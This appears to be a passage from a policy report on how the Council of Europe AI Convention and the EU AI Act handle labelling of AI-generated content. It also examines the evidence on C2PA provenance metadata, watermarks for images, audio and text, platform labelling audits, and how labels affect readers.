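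Letrône and Hayashi conclude that the Convention "does not propose any labelling obligation for states or for AI businesses". In their view, it only confirms that identifying AI-generated content is important, as many non-binding documents had already done, while the AI Act creates clear obligations. They add that the Convention's looser treatment of private companies limits its usefulness against disinformation.

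They are right about businesses, and right that no state has to choose labels, but the comparison with non-binding documents goes too far. A government can ignore a UN recommendation without breaking the law, whereas a Party to the Convention without any requirement to identify AI-generated content would breach Article 8, at least for its own public authorities. The treaty therefore sets a minimum, though a very low one.

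If Stoyanova is right that human rights law determines what counts as "adequate", that law might raise the standard Article 8 sets. Letrône and Hayashi link labelling to freedom of expression and the right to form opinions freely, because people cannot form their own view of events if others present fabricated content as real. They leave open whether these rights oblige states to act against private companies. The same rights can also be a reason against labelling. Letrône and Hayashi warn that marks which make content traceable could expose what people create or watch, and that disclosing authorship could discourage them from speaking. For example, an exiled activist who uses AI to disguise their face in a video has good reason to want a mark that identifies the software but not the user.

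### How the EU applies the Convention

The Commission's proposal for ratifying the Convention provided that the EU would implement it exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant EU law (EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265*), so the EU does not intend to write new rules for Article 8. Article 50 of the AI Act therefore implements the clause on AI-generated content, and it goes well beyond what that clause requires.

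Article 50 does not impose duties on social media companies as such, but other EU law fills part of this gap. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks from their services. A code of conduct on disinformation is now part of that framework, and its signatories recognise the potential of tools that let users check where content came from.

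Article 27(2) of the Convention requires EU countries that are Parties to apply EU rules, where such rules exist, in their dealings with one another, without prejudice to the treaty's object and purpose. They must still apply the Convention in full towards other Parties. If France and Germany both joined and disagreed about labels on political videos, they would settle the matter under the AI Act. The Convention would apply if Japan had also joined and raised the same complaint against Germany.

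The provision also covers countries outside the EU to the extent that EU rules bind them. The Council of Europe says this means states that take part in the EU's internal market, as Norway does through the European Economic Area. Article 27(2) has little effect for now because no EU country has signed the Convention in its own name.

### A deepfake of a candidate

Suppose a campaign consultant uses a commercial video generator to make a video that falsely shows a rival candidate admitting to taking bribes, then posts it on social media a week before the election.

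In an EU country, the company behind the generator must mark the video as AI-generated or altered in a machine-readable format. The consultant, who is a deployer because they use the tool professionally, must clearly disclose, from the first viewing, that AI generated or altered the video. This duty is lighter only if the video is evidently satirical, and even then the consultant must disclose the use of AI in some suitable way. A market surveillance authority could fine a consultant who left the label off, but probably not until long after the election.

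An unpaid supporter who makes the same video at home has no duty to label it, because someone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. The company must still mark the video. The AI Act also covers a consultant working outside the EU if people use the video inside it. Article 50 permits the video if the consultant labels it properly, but whether its false accusation is lawful depends on other law, such as the rules on defamation and elections.

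Outside the EU, a voter or the candidate would have to rely on national law, because the Convention puts no duties on the consultant. Norway has chosen to apply the treaty's principles to private actors. Once the treaty binds it, Norway would need an adequate requirement for identifying AI-generated content, and that requirement would have to cover private campaigning. It could place the duty on the consultant, the company behind the generator, or both. Ukraine chose the looser option and could try to rely on a voluntary code for political parties and advertising agencies.

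Article 5(2) would apply in both countries if they ratified the Convention. It requires measures that "seek to protect" democratic processes, including people's ability to form opinions freely, and the drafters mention action against disinformation as an example. They also state that the article does not change existing standards on freedom of expression, including those for political advertising. A government could cite Article 5(2) to support a law on election deepfakes, but could not use it to justify restrictions that human rights law forbids.

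The obligation would be stricter if a ministry's press office made the video to help the governing party, or hired the consultant to make it. Any Party would then need requirements for identifying AI-generated content that covered the ministry and its consultant, regardless of how it had chosen to treat private actors.

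## Whether watermarks and labels work

Whether labels and watermarks meet paragraph 59's condition of "proven effectiveness" depends on technical evidence. Much of that evidence comes from the European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026), which independent experts wrote to inform the Code of Practice. All three studies concluded that no single technique meets every requirement of Article 50 of the AI Act.

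### Signed provenance metadata

The main standard for signed metadata about a file's origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft, Google and the BBC. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, explains how it works. Suppose a company's image generator produces a picture of a flooded street:

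1. The software writes a record, called a manifest, stating that AI made the picture, which model it used and when.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image data, and adds this to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the company holds, and attaches a certificate identifying the company.
4. A platform that receives the picture recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the company's public key and looks for the company on a list of trusted signers. If everything matches, it can tell viewers that AI generated the picture.

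Editing programs can add their own manifests, so the file carries a record of its history. Cameras can sign real photographs in the same way. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to do so, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

Nobody can forge the signature without the key, but it guarantees only that the record has not changed. C2PA does not require anyone to check the claims before signing them. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that a file's history does not settle whether its content is true, since a properly signed photograph of a 2019 flood is still misleading if someone presents it as last week's. Fritz also objects that the standard accepts signatures whose certificates have expired or been revoked.

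The larger problem is that files easily lose the metadata that records how they were made. Many platforms strip it from uploads to save space or protect privacy, and converting a file can also remove it. Readers therefore can't tell how someone made a file from the fact that its metadata is missing.

### Watermarks in images and sound

Unlike metadata, a watermark is part of the content itself. A watermarking system has an embedder, a secret key and a detector. Older methods slightly alter a finished picture, while newer ones add the watermark during generation. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually refine it into a picture. The embedder uses the key to choose starting noise that contains a hidden pattern, and the detector works backwards from the picture to estimate that noise and look for the pattern. If the pattern never changes, the pictures become less varied and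 outsiders can learn the pattern more easily, so some recent designs use a new pattern for each picture.

Fritz expects a good image watermark to cause few false alarms and to survive resizing, compression and moderate cropping well. This assessment relies partly on Google's own claims for its SynthID watermark, and Fritz notes that Google had not published enough about the image and video versions for outsiders to judge them. There is less evidence for video, because developers designed most video watermarks to protect copyright and did not test them on AI-generated content.

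*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026) examines two open-source audio watermarking systems. AudioSeal uses a neural network to repeat a 32-bit message throughout a recording, while Audiowmark embeds a 128-bit message using conventional signal processing. Both are close to 100% accurate on untouched recordings, but most audio reaches listeners in compressed form. In a 2023 experiment cited in the paper, common modifications raised Audiowmark's error rate from about 3% of its bits to 14%. A neural method called WavMark kept errors to about 0.5% under similar conditions. Later research found that all available audio watermarks remain vulnerable to some kinds of processing that listeners barely notice.

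### Statistical watermarks in text

A text watermark has to lie in the choice of words. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, describes the best-known method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one word fragment) and gives each possible next word a probability. Before each choice, the watermarking program uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then raises the probability of the green words. The model can still pick a red word where the sentence needs one, and readers don't notice the watermark. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words, even without access to the model.

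If half the vocabulary is green, someone who has never seen the lists will use green words about half the time. A 200-word text will then contain about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7. Suppose the detector counts 130:

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

The count is 4.2 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high, so this is strong evidence of a watermark.

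If an editor rewrites half the text, the 100 remaining words contain about 65 green ones and the 100 new words about 50, for a total of about 115. The score falls to z = 15/√50 ≈ 2.1, which about one in 50 unmarked texts would reach by chance. A detector using the threshold of 4 from Puccetti's worked example would flag the original but not the edited version.

Length matters just as much. When 65% of the words are green, z equals 0.3 times the square root of the number of words. A 50-word message scores only 2.1, and a text needs about 180 words to reach 4, or more than 700 words if someone has rewritten half of it. A stronger watermark raises the score. In Puccetti's example, 72 green words out of 100 give 4.4. But most methods become much less reliable below 30 to 50 words, and computer code is harder to watermark because it leaves little freedom to choose between alternatives.

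Puccetti found in late 2025 that no major provider offered the public an easy way to check whether its model had written a text. Anthropic has since announced plans to watermark text from its Claude models. Southern (2026) cautions in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* that the absence of a mark will not prove that a person wrote a text.

### Removal and forgery

A watermark that survives small edits also survives edits that change the meaning. If someone alters a few words of marked medical advice and makes it dangerous, a detector may still attribute the text to the AI provider. Signed metadata has the opposite weakness, because any alteration breaks the signature, but the whole record is easy to lose. Puccetti rates five methods for text:

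| Method | Accuracy | Resistance to editing | What an outsider needs to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the choice of words | Very high | Moderate | Considerable expertise |
| Signal built into the model itself | High | Moderate | Many sample texts |
| Signed metadata | Near-perfect while attached | None | The secret key |
| Provider's log of past outputs | Very high | High | Considerable expertise |
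| Detector that looks for traces of AI in unmarked text | High | Moderate | Many sample texts |

These are one expert's judgements, and most of the underlying tests took place in laboratories. Puccetti and Fritz both recommend combining metadata with watermarks, so that one may survive if the other is lost, but a determined person can still defeat the combination. Researchers disagree about how easily. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, someone can remove any text watermark without harming the text. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the Zhang team's attack in 2025 and found that watermarks can withstand it in practice. Fritz expects a continuing arms race.

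The evidence would undermine a government's claim that no marking technique works, but it does not support a rule that treats unmarked content as human-made.

### Who marks content, and who shows the marks

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, one from a neutral prompt and one from a prompt that asked for an obvious deepfake. They checked the files, the documentation and any available code for marks. Only 19 systems (38%) used a machine-readable mark. Twelve used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark; Google's Gemini used both.

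Of the 10 systems from companies that ran their own model in their own product, 8 marked their images. Only 11 of the other 40 did, and most of those 40 were apps and websites built on someone else's model. Nine of the 50 systems put a visible notice on the image, but five of these let users remove it, so only four (8%) always labelled deepfakes. The marking duty did not yet apply, so these figures describe voluntary practice. A more recent audit of social media platforms, *Drowning in AI Slop* (September 2026), found AI signals in the metadata of test files from Meta, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway.

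Platforms often fail to label AI-generated content. In October 2025, the news site Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools. Indicator posted more than 200 items in a second audit in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

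Incompatible formats explain some of the failures. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that Meta's AI tool uses an IPTC metadata field to mark images as synthetic. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Platforms also discard marks they could have read. In a test reproduced by the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post posted a video with intact C2PA data to eight platforms. None kept the data, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was synthetic.

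Even a platform that recognises a fake may label it inconsistently. In 2025, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, criticised Meta for labelling only some copies of a manipulated item. The board called this "incoherent and unjustifiable" (Euronews, 2025). In the example of the fake bribery confession, voters might see no notice even if the generator marked the video perfectly.

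### What labels do to readers

A visible label can also have unintended effects on readers. In 2024 Altay and Gilardi published two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling headlines "false". Altay and Gilardi attribute the effect to readers assuming that AI wrote the headlines without human supervision. A newspaper that honestly labels an accurate article may therefore lose some of its readers' trust.

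Labels seem to offer less protection against persuasion. In 2025 Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI wrote the message, told others that a human expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly all the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much their opinions shifted. This is less worrying than it may sound, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote it.

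Fabricated evidence is different because it can influence people even when they know it is fake. In experiments published in 2026, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing and warned them that the videos were fake. The videos still influenced judgements of guilt, even among people who believed the warning. Voters could learn from a clear label where the bribery video came from, but the label might not undo the damage to the candidate.

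Labelling some content may make unlabelled content seem more credible than it is. In a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, participants rated headlines without warnings as more accurate when some false headlines carried warnings. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. AI labels may work differently from these fact-checking warnings, but the finding is a reason for concern when platforms miss a third or more of synthetic posts.

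### The dispute over marking

In the third round of talks on the Code of Practice, in 2026, industry representatives objected to compliance costs and overly prescriptive rules, and questioned what was technically feasible. Smaller companies feared burdens that large platforms could absorb more easily. Piracy Monitor's *EC AI Office* reports that civil society groups and researchers wanted stronger safeguards, clearer disclosure and more consistent rules across platforms. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation WITNESS drew a similar conclusion from Indicator's March audit and called for a sector-wide approach.

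Critics often point out that people who intend to deceive will avoid marks. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) emphasises that they can strip metadata or run tools on their own computers. Fritz accepts this but argues that marks make deception harder and reduce casual misuse. Authorities can use detectors that look for traces of AI in unmarked files. These are 80% to 99% accurate in controlled tests, but much less reliable on output from unfamiliar generators. Marking is therefore most useful for the large volume of content that nobody has tried to disguise.

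*Dream machine* (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, would concentrate on marking real media instead. This works well where an institution controls the originals. Serra and colleagues suggest that a parliament could store digital fingerprints of its official recordings, so that anyone could check a suspicious clip against them. Applied to everyone, the approach would be harsh on people with older phones, whose genuine footage would carry no proof.

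Watermarking is harder to ensure with open-weight models, because anyone can download them and then retrain them or run them without the program that adds the watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no watermark in many systems built on models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, although both companies include watermarking in some of their models. Puccetti proposes building the watermark into the model's weights, which makes it weaker, and opposes restricting open models to solve the problem. Article 50 covers open-source systems too, but an authority will struggle to enforce it against an anonymous developer.

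False positives can harm honest authors. Researchers commonly test detectors at a false positive rate of 1%, which would mean ten wrongful accusations for every thousand essays that students wrote themselves. Puccetti notes that a large provider may need a rate below one in a million. A detector with a stricter threshold makes fewer false accusations but misses more AI-generated text. Authors also need a way to correct mistakes. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 13 social media platforms say they label AI content automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when their own work is mislabelled.

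Letrône and Hayashi's concern about traceable speech has a technical basis. A watermark can carry a user's identity, and a provider that logs outputs keeps a record of what people create. Fritz adds that checking a C2PA record stored on a company's server can reveal who is viewing which content. Article 50 requires only a sign that AI made or altered the content, so none of this is necessary to comply with it. The risk comes from pressure to add more. For example, *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* criticises existing provenance systems because they identify the tool and not the person responsible for harm.

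Marks also don't distinguish AI-assisted work from AI-made work. A watermark shows that a model chose the words, but not whether a person supplied the ideas, and Puccetti knows of no method that measures the difference. Serra and colleagues would separate cleaning up a recording from cloning a voice to say something new, but many uses fall in between. Signed metadata can record individual edits, which would allow more precise labels than "AI-generated".

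Finally, marks help little if each company can read only its own. In August 2026 Indicator found detectors for just six of 13 companies, and fooled all but one of the detectors. Companies may be starting to converge on shared marks, since *Drowning in AI Slop* detected Google's SynthID watermark in images from OpenAI and Runway. But the standard checker for C2PA data returned an error on files from Kling AI, which uses another format. Shared detectors also let attackers test whether they have removed a mark. Puccetti suggests a public verifier that would check a text's metadata and then query every participating provider. Users would no longer need a separate tool for each company, but providers would join voluntarily, and the verifier could not recognise text from those that stayed out.
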